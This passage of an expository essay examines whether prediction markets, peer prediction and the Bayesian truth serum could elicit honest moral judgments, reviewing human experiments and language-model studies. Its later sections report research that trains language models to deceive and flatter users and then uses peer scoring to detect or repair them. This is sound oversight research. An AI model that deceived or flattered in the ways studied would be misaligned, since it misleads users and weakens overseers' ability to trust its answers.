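4. The last five forecasters receive the flat fee. Everyone else earns a score that depends on how much closer she moved the forecast to the last report.

If the previous forecast was *q*₀, Ann reports *q* and the last report is *r*, she earns

*r* ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀)].

Suppose Ann raises the forecast from 60% to 70%. She earns 0.11 points if the final forecast is 90% and loses 0.07 if it is 50%. Copying the previous forecast earns zero, so a group that agreed to repeat one number would earn nothing from the scores.

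Showing Ann's report to later forecasters removes her reason to hedge, because if they believe her and report honestly, she should expect the last report to equal her own credence on average. But it also lets her mislead them. The score is highest when two forecasters agree and are both nearly certain, so Ann may want to make the last forecaster more confident than the evidence justifies.

Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster whose signal leads her to a credence of either 49% or 99%, followed by someone who knows almost nothing more. They score her only on how close her forecast is to the next one, without subtracting the previous forecast's score. If her credence is 49% and she says so, she earns −0.69. If she says 99% instead, the next forecaster believes her, and she earns about −0.06.

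The lie no longer scores better than honesty once the last forecaster has enough evidence of his own. If he can also draw on three new signals, each right 80% of the time, lying still scores better, at −0.53. With four, it scores −0.85, and honesty is better. With more evidence, the last report approaches 100% for a true claim and 0% for a false one, so Ann's score approaches what she would get if she were scored against someone who knew the answer. The last five people in the example receive a flat fee because too little evidence arrives after their reports to keep them honest.

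The number of signals needed depends heavily on how informative each one is. If each signal is right only 60% of the time, Ann would need more than 30 of them after her report for honesty to pay better. If moral impressions are only weak evidence of moral truth, the market would have to pay flat fees to many people.

### A shared starting point and separate evidence

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when enough forecasters come after each person being scored. Two of the proof's assumptions are particularly hard to satisfy for ethical questions.

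The first is a common prior. Judges in the peer-prediction panel needed to share assumptions about one another's opinions, but here forecasters must also start with the same credence in the moral claim. Suppose Ann's credence is 70%, and she thinks the last forecaster is equally likely to be a committed vegetarian who will say 95% or a cattle farmer who will say 10%. If the reports in between won't change either one's answer, Ann's best report is 52.5%, as it would be if her credence were 20%. Later forecasters would also struggle to learn from the reports, because 95% might reflect new evidence or just a vegetarian's starting point.

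The second assumption, which surrogate scoring also needed, is that people's signals are independent once the true answer is fixed. If five people each find the case against factory farming compelling, and their signals are independent and each right 80% of the time, someone who started at 50% should now be 99.9% sure. If all five were moved by the same documentary, they have only one signal between them, and the right credence is 80%. But Ann still does best by reporting 99.9% if she expects the last forecaster to count that signal five times.

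Srinivasan and colleagues note that ordinary prediction markets need the same kind of independence for theory to guarantee that traders will be honest. But in an ordinary market, anyone who has counted the same evidence five times is eventually penalised when the outcome is known, whereas in a self-resolving market, a mistake that everyone shares also determines the payments.

The design also depends on later forecasters knowing more than earlier ones. Bayesian Investor's *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a blog post about the proposal, suggests that it could help with questions such as whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, since people had better evidence in 2024 than in 2020, but would probably be pointless for questions like how many angels can fit on the head of a pin. Moral questions may fall in between. A later forecaster may have heard better arguments about animals, but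 the market would pass on only her predecessors' probabilities, not their arguments.

### Markets about an urn

Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments and call empirical tests the most important next step. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, had already tested a simpler design, in which the closing price settles all the bets. They expected traders to take the question at face value, because its content is the only thing every trader can be sure the others have noticed.

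In each of ten rounds, the researchers randomly split six people into two markets of three and asked both groups for the probability of drawing a black ball from the same urn. Traders received five samples, one minute apart. One market paid according to the true share of black balls, and the other according to its own closing price. The researchers kept the closing time secret so that nobody could make a large bet come true by placing it at the last second.

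The two kinds of market behaved similarly, but the self-resolving ones were more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.012 against 0.033. Almost all of that advantage came from one round, in which the true share was 28%, the ordinary market closed at 72%, and the self-resolving market closed at 24%. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that the experiment was too small for statistical conclusions. The instructions described the price as the market's judgment in light of the samples, which may also have encouraged traders to take the question at face value. Two of the six traders didn't clearly understand how the markets differed. Another, who did understand, saw no alternative to following the samples and assuming everyone else was doing the same.

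Coordinating on the truth is also unusually easy with an urn. Traders had no reason to favour black or white balls, and the samples were independent draws from a source everyone knew about. With a claim about meat, traders would all know the popular answer and could coordinate on that instead.

### Could someone fix the price?

A trader who wants a high market price on the claim that factory farming is wrong could keep buying until the price rose. In an ordinary market, other traders would have a chance to profit by betting against the manipulator, because the outcome will eventually show that the price was wrong. If the closing price settles the bets instead, as Bayesian Investor thinks Abramowicz's *Predictocracy* intended, other traders can't count on the price being corrected, and they may do better by following the manipulator. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams didn't test this, but they warn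 that the slightest sign of manipulation might stop traders from taking the question at face value.

Random stopping partly protects against manipulation. According to *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, if *M* of the *N* traders are manipulators pushing in the same direction, the chance that one of them makes the last report is *M*/*N*. Three manipulators among 25 traders would have a 12% chance of making the report that sets everyone's reward. If honest traders are common, a manipulator will probably lose money, because an honest report will usually decide her score.

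This estimate may be too low, because manipulators can also influence the honest traders who come after them. In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, later forecasters treat any plausible report as honest, and the report's effect fades only as new evidence arrives. The flat fee also protects some manipulators from losses. If the market has a 4% chance of closing after each report and pays a flat fee for the last five, each trader has an 18% chance of receiving the fee whatever she reports.

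A more basic worry in the post is whether the honest traders would stay honest. According to the post, this is plausible if there is even a small chance that the truth will eventually settle the market, but less so if everyone knows that it never will. Most moral claims would fall into the second case.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several of the last reports, which would make it harder for one person to set the result. An organiser could also reserve the final places for people it trusts. For a moral claim, the organiser would then need to know whose moral judgment to trust, which is the same problem as choosing a panel.

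## Do these rewards make people more honest?

The theorems behind peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum assume that people apply Bayes' rule correctly and care only about their scores. Real respondents may do neither, so only experiments can show whether the rewards make them more honest. Most of the experiments have tested the truth serum. Lehmann reviewed the experiments, judged the evidence sparse and generally weak, and could not yet recommend these methods for science, policy or business.

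### Made-up names, coins and dice

Researchers can catch false answers by asking about things that don't exist. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked 133 people which of 72 items, such as historic names and scientific terms, they recognised. A third of the items were made up. The researchers told some participants that a scoring method invented by an MIT professor rewarded honesty, and that the top third of scorers would earn $25 each. They asked the others to be honest and gave $25 to a third of them at random. Within each group, some people also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

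In a second experiment, with 117 students, the truth serum group earned money in proportion to their information scores and saw the payments after every item. The competing reward for claiming to recognise an item rose to 25 cents.

| Incentive | Real items recognised, first experiment | Made-up items, first experiment | Real items, second experiment | Made-up items, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
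| Neither | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Pay for claiming recognition | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| Both | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

The truth serum groups claimed to recognise fewer made-up items and nearly as many real ones, even when exaggerating earned them extra money. In another experiment, all 70 people could earn a small reward by exaggerating. Those under the truth serum claimed to recognise 21% of the made-up items, compared with 52% for those who had signed a solemn oath to tell the truth.

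Some of the remaining errors were probably sincere. In the second experiment, 54% of people in the truth-serum-only group said they recognised "interjunction", an invented grammatical term that looks very much like "interjection".

Researchers can also test honesty with coins and dice, because they know what a large group of honest people would report. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked 3,854 online workers to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for each head they reported. They told about half of the workers, the truth serum group, that an algorithm would measure their honesty and that the top third would earn a 50-cent bonus. Tails made up 43% of the reports in the control group and 47% in the truth serum group. If nobody reported a head as a tail, the control group misreported about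 14% of its tails as heads, and the truth serum group about 6%.

In a similar experiment, 3,007 people rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. The truth serum again brought the reports closer to what fair dice would produce, though people still reported too many high rolls. Higher pay without the truth serum did not make people more honest in either experiment.

### The score or the promise?

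In most of these experiments, the researchers promised participants that honest answers would earn more but did not explain how the scoring worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it depends on people believing the promise, whether or not the organiser calculates any scores. Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty may explain some of their results, and that the threat of an angry god might have worked as well.

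The coin experiment is hard to explain any other way. Someone who flips a fair coin learns nothing about anyone else's flips, so if the others are honest, the score gives her no reason to tell the truth. In the dice experiment, one group could see the current score for each answer while choosing, and another had only the promise. The group that saw the scores was slightly more honest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

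The promise that honesty earns the highest expected score is also not quite true, because under the truth serum it holds only if other people are honest and the theory's assumptions are met. Weaver and Prelec calculated the truth-serum scores that people who were paid only to exaggerate would have received. Claiming to recognise a made-up item would have earned them 0.23 points on average, and denying it 0.08. These people had apparently exaggerated more than they expected one another to, which made the false answer surprisingly common. Lehmann worries that respondents who discover such exceptions will stop trusting experimenters.

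Weaver and Prelec came closest to testing the score by itself in an experiment with 27 people. They told participants only that payments would depend on each person's answers and those of earlier participants, and did not mention honesty. Participants saw their payments after every item and gradually claimed to recognise fewer made-up items. By the last quarter of the survey, they claimed to recognise fewer than the second experiment's control group, which was not paid for honesty. But the researchers had fixed the payments in advance, using scores from the second experiment, and did not ask for predictions. Participants were learning from payments that were already low for false claims, so the experiment can't show that a new group would reach the honest equilibrium by itself.

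Lehmann describes a better test of a related method, the Bayesian market, in which people bet on how many others will give a certain answer. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was best. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the real one, and could draw a marble from it by doing a tedious task. Those in the Bayesian market did more tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people paid for choosing the right box. Rewards based on other people's answers can therefore motivate effort, at least when everyone is studying the same box.

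Explaining how answers are scored does not always help. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson gave participants clear information about the incentives under a proper scoring rule, and more than 40% of reports were wrong even though the researchers had told participants the correct probability. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* lists the truth serum among 14 ways of encouraging online workers to judge content carefully. Lehmann reports that workers who were only told that honesty would pay were more accurate than workers paid by a proper scoring rule.

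### Moral and political opinions

The philosopher Philipp Schoenegger proposed using the truth serum in experimental philosophy, where researchers survey people's intuitions about philosophical cases. In a first test, it changed the pattern of answers to four of seven statements, those about knowledge, free choice, truth and determinism. It made no significant difference to the three about modesty, torture and moral responsibility, the topics closest to a moral judgment.

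Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated the test with 706 people and tried to find out which part of the method mattered. Ostojic (2022), in *Understanding the key ingredients of the Bayesian Truth Serum*, approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. They divided participants into four groups:

- The first received a flat fee.
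- The second could also earn a £1 bonus for "quality" answers, with no mention of honesty.
- The third predicted other people's answers to each question while answering it, for a flat fee.
- The fourth received the full truth serum, with the predictions, the bonus and the promise that honesty would pay.

The truth serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the flat-fee group's on any of the seven statements, though the difference on the modesty statement was very close to significant. The researchers measured the differences with Cramér's V, which is zero when two groups give identical answers, and had decided in advance to treat effects of up to 0.1 as null. If all seven answers were equally popular at first, a V of 0.1 would mean that six or seven people in every hundred had switched answers. The average V was 0.087, compared with 0.117 in the original study.

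Zoltan Dienes, whose comments appear in Ostojic's *Reassessing the use of the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), objected that if an effect of 0.1 is interesting, so is one of 0.09, and that the study was too small to detect it reliably. He recommended reserving judgment, and Schoenegger and Verheyen reserved theirs on whether researchers should adopt the method. But V can't be negative, so chance differences between the groups always push it up. With about 170 people in each group, V would average around 0.10 even if both groups were treated identically. The observed V is therefore no evidence of an effect, although it can't rule out a small one.

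The study also did not identify which part of the truth serum treatment was responsible for any effect. On the researchers' main test, the truth serum group differed from the bonus group on two statements and from the prediction group on one. That test treats one group's answers as exact, ignoring that another sample might have answered differently. When the researchers allowed for chance variation in both groups, no two groups differed significantly on any statement.

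Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, chose statements they expected people to be embarrassed to endorse, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They predicted that the truth serum would make people agree more. Their 877 participants rated ten statements from 1 to 5, giving totals between 10 and 50. The researchers paid one truth serum group any bonuses at the end, and paid another group half of its bonuses midway through to show that they would pay.

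| Group | People | Average agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 295 | 25.0 |
| Truth serum | 289 | 23.1 |
| Truth serum with a midway payment | 293 | 22.9 |

Agreement fell by about a third of a standard deviation, far more than chance would plausibly produce. The midway payment made no detectable difference.

Neville and Williams offer two explanations. People who knew that researchers would rank their answers may have tried harder to look respectable, in which case the truth serum made them less honest. Alternatively, some of the respectable answers may have been the honest ones, in which case it made people more honest. Someone might at first agree that younger people are more productive at work, for example, then reject the idea after thinking about it. The answers alone can't show which explanation is right. Nor can the time people took, since only one of the two truth serum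 groups spent longer than the flat-fee group on the first half of the survey.

### When nobody knows the honest answer

Suppose 70% of people call it wrong to buy factory-farmed meat, and using the truth serum raises that share to 75%. Some people might have stopped hiding their real opinion, or thought harder and changed it. Others might have guessed which answer the researchers wanted, or been influenced by having to predict other people's answers. An organiser who saw only the two percentages couldn't tell which of these caused the increase.

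Frank and colleagues let people choose their own pay, from 10 cents to $1, for completing a quiz. Fewer people asked for the full dollar under the truth serum. The researchers inferred that the answers had become more honest, because answers had become more honest in the coin and dice experiments. They could not check this directly, because nobody knows how much each person honestly thought the quiz was worth.

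*Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their own research. Those given an incentive to tell the truth admitted to more questionable practices, and the increase was greatest for the practices that psychologists found hardest to defend. Researchers who ask about embarrassing behaviour often assume that more admissions mean more honesty. That seems reasonable here, since few people would falsely admit to something that makes them look bad.

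*More is not always better* (2018) tested other methods of asking sensitive questions without assuming that more admissions mean more honest answers. Its 6,505 participants played dice games that rewarded cheating, then answered a question about whether they had cheated. The researchers could see who cheated in one game and estimate how many people cheated in the other, so they could look for false confessions as well as false denials. A similar test of moral opinions would need some independent evidence of what each person believes.

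It is also less clear which moral answers count as confessions. Someone might be embarrassed to call factory farming wrong among cattle farmers, or to call it permissible among vegetarians. An organiser who doesn't know which group a respondent wants to impress can't predict whether greater honesty would shift her answer towards "wrong" or "permissible".

### Learning to coordinate

Peer prediction can make people less honest. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a peer prediction game over many rounds. In each round, players received one of two signals and reported one of two answers. The researchers showed them what every combination of answers would pay. According to Lehmann, players soon began to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honest ones, while a control group paid a fixed fee was more truthful.

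Lehmann notes that the design made collusion easy, because each round had only four possible outcomes and players had plenty of time to learn. The design also favoured the fixed fee, since players received their signals without effort and lost nothing by reporting them. If players had needed to study a difficult question first, those on a fixed fee might have done less work.

Feedback on payments helped Weaver and Prelec's participants learn to be honest, but it helped Gao and colleagues' players learn to collude. An organiser who shows a moral panel its scores after each claim can't be sure whether the judges will learn honesty or collusion. The judges might even coordinate without learning to, because a socially respectable answer is an obvious one for everyone to choose.

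### Wanting to look good

The most encouraging evidence on such questions comes from votes about charity, where researchers can compare what people say with what they do when real money is at stake. Weaver and Prelec asked 114 people to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. Lehmann describes a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee, in which students voted on two other public causes.

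| Type of vote | In favour, Weaver and Prelec | In favour, Barrage and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Real money | 44% | 40% |
| Hypothetical | 76% | 81% |
| Hypothetical, with the truth serum | 47% | 66% |

The truth serum removed nearly all of the exaggeration in the first experiment and over a third of it in the second. Weaver and Prelec's groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so their result is also consistent with a partial correction like Barrage and Lee's. In the second experiment, warning people that hypothetical votes tend to be too generous worked as well as the truth serum.

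The promise, not the score, must have produced the change in Weaver and Prelec's experiment, because people voted only once and had no feedback on that vote beforehand. The score would have encouraged the opposite change, because voting for the donation was surprisingly common and earned 0.35 points, while voting against it lost 0.10.

A real vote can show whether someone would give up $4, but no such test can reveal how confident someone is in a moral claim. A person who is 90% sure that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong may still buy it. Weaver and Prelec also warn that some flattering answers are not deliberate lies, because people may deceive themselves to feel good about who they are, and even a large payment may not change that. For stigmatised subjects, Weaver and Prelec suggest that anonymity may work better than payment, but it is hard to pay people for their answers without keeping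 track of who gave them.

If enough people give the respectable answer, the truth serum can also penalize those who don't. On the panel judging factory-farmed meat, suppose that 60% of judges find the claim compelling and half of the dissenters say "wrong" to look good, so that 80% of the answers are "wrong". Judges who expected everyone to be honest would have predicted only 73% on average. Saying "wrong" then earns 0.09 points, and an honest "permissible" loses 0.27, although it would have earned 0.42 if every dissenter had been honest. A dissenter who expected this would have a financial reason to lie as well as a social one.

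## What happens when language models are scored this way?

A reward can make people more honest only if they understand it or believe what the organiser says about it. Training can make a language model's high-scoring answers more likely without the developer having to persuade the model of anything. Researchers have therefore used peer prediction and the truth serum both to grade models and to train them. They have mostly tested the results on questions with known answers, leaving those answers out of the scoring and using them afterwards to measure accuracy.

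### A small model in the organiser's place

In Miller and colleagues' scheme, the organiser needs the common prior to work out what one person's answer implies about another's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give this job to a language model, which they call the expert. Several other models, the participants, answer the same question. The scoring then works like this:

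1. The expert reads the question and gives the probability that one participant, the target, would produce the answer it did.
2. The expert reads a second participant's answer and gives the probability again. This second participant is the source.
3. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
4. The organiser repeats this for every pair of participants, and for every expert if there are several, and adds up each participant's scores as a source.

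Language models generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so the expert can score whole paragraphs. In these experiments, it scored the participants' reasoning as well as their conclusions, in texts that were typically 300 to 1,000 words long.

On the panel judging factory-farmed meat, an expert that knew the common prior would expect 75% of judges to say "wrong", and 66% after reading one judge's answer of "permissible". A dissenter who honestly answers "permissible" then has an expected score of 0.66 × ln(0.66 / 0.75) + 0.34 × ln(0.34 / 0.25) = 0.020. Answering "wrong" instead gives an expected score of −0.018. The difference is the same as under Miller and colleagues' scheme, because subtracting the first prediction's log score changes both scores by the same amount.

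Qiu and colleagues' first theorem shows that if all the participants and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives higher scores. Their second theorem allows different priors, provided they come from the same population and don't differ too much, but it needs a large pool. Suppose seeing one answer never changes the probability of another by more than a factor of 2.7, and no two priors differ by more than the same factor. The organiser would then need nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts to be 95% sure that nobody could gain more than 0.1 points by lying about a question with four possible answers. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the second theorem can't explain its success.

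### Training away lies and flattery

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. To repair it, they had four copies of the original model, one of them told to deceive, answer exam questions. An expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

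The damaged model recovered less when the researchers trained it on a judge model's direct ratings of the answers than it did with peer prediction, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. But peer prediction had little effect on ordinary models that hadn't been trained to deceive, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can repair a deceptive model than that it can improve an ordinary one.

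Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum against sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They attached a user's opinion to a true/false question and had one model answer it 64 times, each time also predicting how people would answer. These responses acted as the panel, and because they all came from the same model and prompt, assuming a common prior was more natural than it would be with a panel of people.

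After training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 4% of 100 test questions, down from 23%. The model's accuracy when shown that opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers instead reduced the rate of changed answers to 5%, so the truth serum did about as well without an answer key. When the researchers repeated the training on four other models, they found a significant reduction in only one, and only with one of the two prompts they tested.

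The incentive for honesty may not have caused the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions, whose score doesn't depend on the model's own answer, cut the changes by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full score. Witkowski and Parkes's robust version, which has a stronger guarantee for small groups, did not reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that giving rarer answers higher rewards matters more than making honesty an equilibrium, but they can't rule out that the robust version's scores were too noisy.

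They also stress that their method rewards a model for giving the answer its own knowledge best supports, so a model with false beliefs would keep them.

### Can weak models check strong ones?

An organiser may need to score AI systems that are more capable than any judge it trusts. Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive copies of models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using expert models with 135 million to 7 billion. Peer prediction became better at telling honest copies from deceptive ones as the copies grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when the copies were more than 100 times the expert's size. A model acting as judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

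Their explanation is that a capable expert can work out the answer itself, so it gains little from the source. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of harm. The expert only needs to predict which answers tend to go together, not which one is right.

The pattern was less regular across individual pairings. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model above the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. But a 7-billion-parameter expert did just as well with a participant about a fifth of its size, and a 3-billion-parameter expert reached only 44% with a participant more than twice its size.

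Telling honest copies from deceptive ones is also easier than telling right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues say that such correlations are always low when one of the two measures has only two values, right and wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because if half the answers were right and the scores followed a bell curve, scores that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have a correlation of about 0.8 with correctness.

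An organiser who used the larger expert would therefore have tended to reward wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on a few questions with known answers. An organiser with only moral claims would have to test the experts on other subjects, and their skill might not carry over to moral claims.

The method can also fail if too many participants deceive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies scored worse than honest ones when only one copy was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest copies usually still scored higher. The deceivers were deliberate and all followed the same instructions, but a panel of models that sincerely shared a moral mistake might be just as hard to correct.

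### Learning from peers or conforming to them?

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) score models by comparing their reports with one another's, without an expert. One model, the generator, answers a question. Three others, the discriminators, each report whether the answer is correct, and the organiser compares their reports and scores them with Kong's determinant rule. An algorithm repeatedly shifts each discriminator towards the reports that score higher, without changing the model's parameters. A majority vote decides the final answer.

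The discriminators came from different base models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tested them on school science questions (ARC), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), all with known answers. The baselines also ended with a majority vote, but used methods such as ranking answers by a model's own probabilities or rewarding a discriminator for agreeing with the generator.

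| Test | Best baseline | Best single discriminator before the game | Majority vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | **91.8%** |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | **87.0%** |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | **70.7%** |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | **22.5%** |

The gains over the best baseline were about 9 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on MMLU, but the gains over the best discriminator working alone were smaller. On GPQA, every method did worse than random guessing, which would score 25% on questions with four options.

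Under Kong's theorem, a discriminator does best by reporting its own judgment. Yet one discriminator's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57% to 86%, so its reports must have changed a great deal. Chen and colleagues describe this as models learning to align with truthful signals from their peers. That is useful when the peers know more about science. On a moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, the same training might move a discriminator away from an unusual but well-founded view. Chen and colleagues limit the method to factual questions.

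Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, trained three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on their joint answers to maths problems. The models answer in turn, each reading the earlier responses, and the last response serves as the joint answer. The method scores each earlier response by how much it raises the probability that the model that wrote it assigns to the joint answer. Each model trains more on its responses with lower scores. For example, a response that scores −3 gets a weight of 0.73, compared with 0.27 for one that scores 3.

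Feng and colleagues say that this corrects the models that are furthest from the joint answer. But according to their published algorithm, each earlier model trains on its own response, so the algorithm most strongly reinforces the responses that predict the joint answer worst. Only the last model trains on the joint answer, though the order changes between rounds so that other models can be last. This makes it hard to say why the method works, but it improved the models' average accuracy on all three tests.

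| Test | Before training | Trained on own answers | Trained on majority answers | Peer-predictive self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq | 15.6% | 15.3% | 15.6% | **18.6%** |
| MATH-500 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 26.2% | **28.1%** |
| MultiArith | 64.5% | 64.7% | 65.6% | **68.8%** |

The models were trained on the same problems, without the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would do better on new ones. Feng and colleagues chose maths because the answers are easy to verify, and their theory assumes that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The last model can check whether 17 × 24 is 408, but it has no comparable way to check whether buying the meat is wrong.

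### When models make the same mistakes

Chen and colleagues assume that the discriminators' reports are independent once the true answer is fixed, and argue that this is natural because the models run separately. But models that run separately may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. The generator and two of the three discriminators were based on models from the same family, Qwen.

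Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues found that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of asking once.

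Agreement between different models can still be useful. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), it was the best available way to choose among 12 candidate answers on every benchmark that still had room for improvement. The paper also measures a "shared-error floor", the mistakes that remain because the models share them.

Choosing the answer that is more common than predicted, as the truth serum's information score does, can get around people's shared mistakes when they underestimate how many others know the right answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that a rule of this kind did no better than a majority vote among language models, which showed much less of this bias.

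Shared training can make copied answers look like evidence. Suppose two workers on a moral survey paste in answers from the same AI model, which calls half the claims "wrong" and always gives the same answer to the same claim. Their answers match on every shared claim and half the time on unrelated claims, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, compared with 0.045 for the honest panel.

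In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried to detect crowd workers who copy their answers from a language model. They used human judgments of whether online comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and of which of two chatbot answers was better. The only answer key for these questions is what people think. On the chatbot comparisons, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other, so a scheme that rewards correlation could pay a worker more for copying GPT-4 than for giving an expert opinion.

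They solve this by having the organiser ask an AI model the same questions and compare workers only within groups of questions that the model answered the same way. In the example above, the two workers would then match on every claim in a group, whether shared or unrelated, and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Human workers would still earn something if they agreed about differences that the model missed.

The researchers tested this by replacing some of the real workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, and others answered mostly at random or gave the most popular label. On the chatbot comparisons, a real worker scored higher than a cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% under Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement and 65% under output agreement. On the comments, the gain over correlated agreement was only one or two percentage points.

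The method works best when the organiser uses the same model as the cheats, and even then some correlation between the cheats' answers remains. It also assumes that human judgment is the standard. On a panel of only AI judges, removing what a reference model would have said could remove a shared insight along with a shared bias.

### How close do the tests come to ethics?

None of these studies scored a model's credence in a contested moral claim. The closest evidence from Qiu and colleagues is the correlation between average scores and accuracy in each subject, which was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest that models' priors may differ less in science than in other fields. If so, moral claims would be hard to score this way.

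A success in mathematics shows that the score can identify better answers without an answer key, at least when correct reasoning helps the expert predict what other models will write. Familiar arguments or a shared ideology could make answers about a moral claim just as predictable, and the organiser would have no accuracy figure to show whether high scores came from these or from correct reasoning.

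Mytsyk and colleagues included 200 "ethical" items, each of which asks a model five questions based on a stereotype. The model passes by answering "false" every time, so the items test whether it keeps rejecting the stereotype, not how it weighs a moral argument. Another 100 items assign the model a side in a debate and measure how long it keeps its first answer while a user disagrees. These items have no correct answer, and a model that ignored five good objections would get full marks.

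## Do the scores track moral truth or shared opinion?

A judge may score high on a moral question because she understands the issue, or only because she knows how the other judges think. The best reason to hope that high scores reflect moral understanding comes from factual questions that most people get wrong.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked 33 people at MIT whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. About 67% said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew about Harrisburg and expected to be in the minority. According to Prelec, the average prediction was that 77% would say yes, so "no" was more common than the group predicted. The researchers call such an answer "surprisingly popular", and their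 rule is to choose it.

The rule doesn't always pick the minority's answer. When the same people judged whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, 64% said yes, and the average prediction was that 59% would. The rule therefore picked the majority's answer, which was correct.

Giving more weight to confident people would not have helped with the Philadelphia question, because both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues prove that answers and credences alone can never identify the right answer, even with an unlimited number of perfect reasoners. In their example, two groups answer different questions, but in each group two-thirds say yes with 67% credence and one-third say no with 83% credence. The right answer is "no" for one group and "yes" for the other, and the two cases can be distinguished only by people's predictions of how others will answer.

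| | Actual share saying yes | Predicted by those saying yes | Predicted by those saying no | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 67% | 86% | 71% | No |
| Second group | 67% | 50% | 25% | Yes |

An organiser who collected only moral credences would therefore lack information that the rule needs.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which they also asked about confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. The improvement over a majority vote was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted a fairly even split. *Beyond Majority Voting* found that a rule of this kind has no such advantage among language models.

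The artwork results suggest how the rule could help with ethics. Art professionals may assume that works worth more than $30,000 are rare, so each of them starts out doubting that an unfamiliar piece is worth that much. A majority vote counts this doubt once for every voter, although they all draw on the same background knowledge. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by calling a work expensive when only about 25% of them did. People judging moral claims may share a similar presumption, for example that whatever most decent people do is probably permissible.

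### Ranking the judges

The truth serum's information score makes the same comparison between actual and predicted shares. Prelec's third theorem showed that the serum's total scores also rank the judges by the probability they gave to the actual distribution of opinion.

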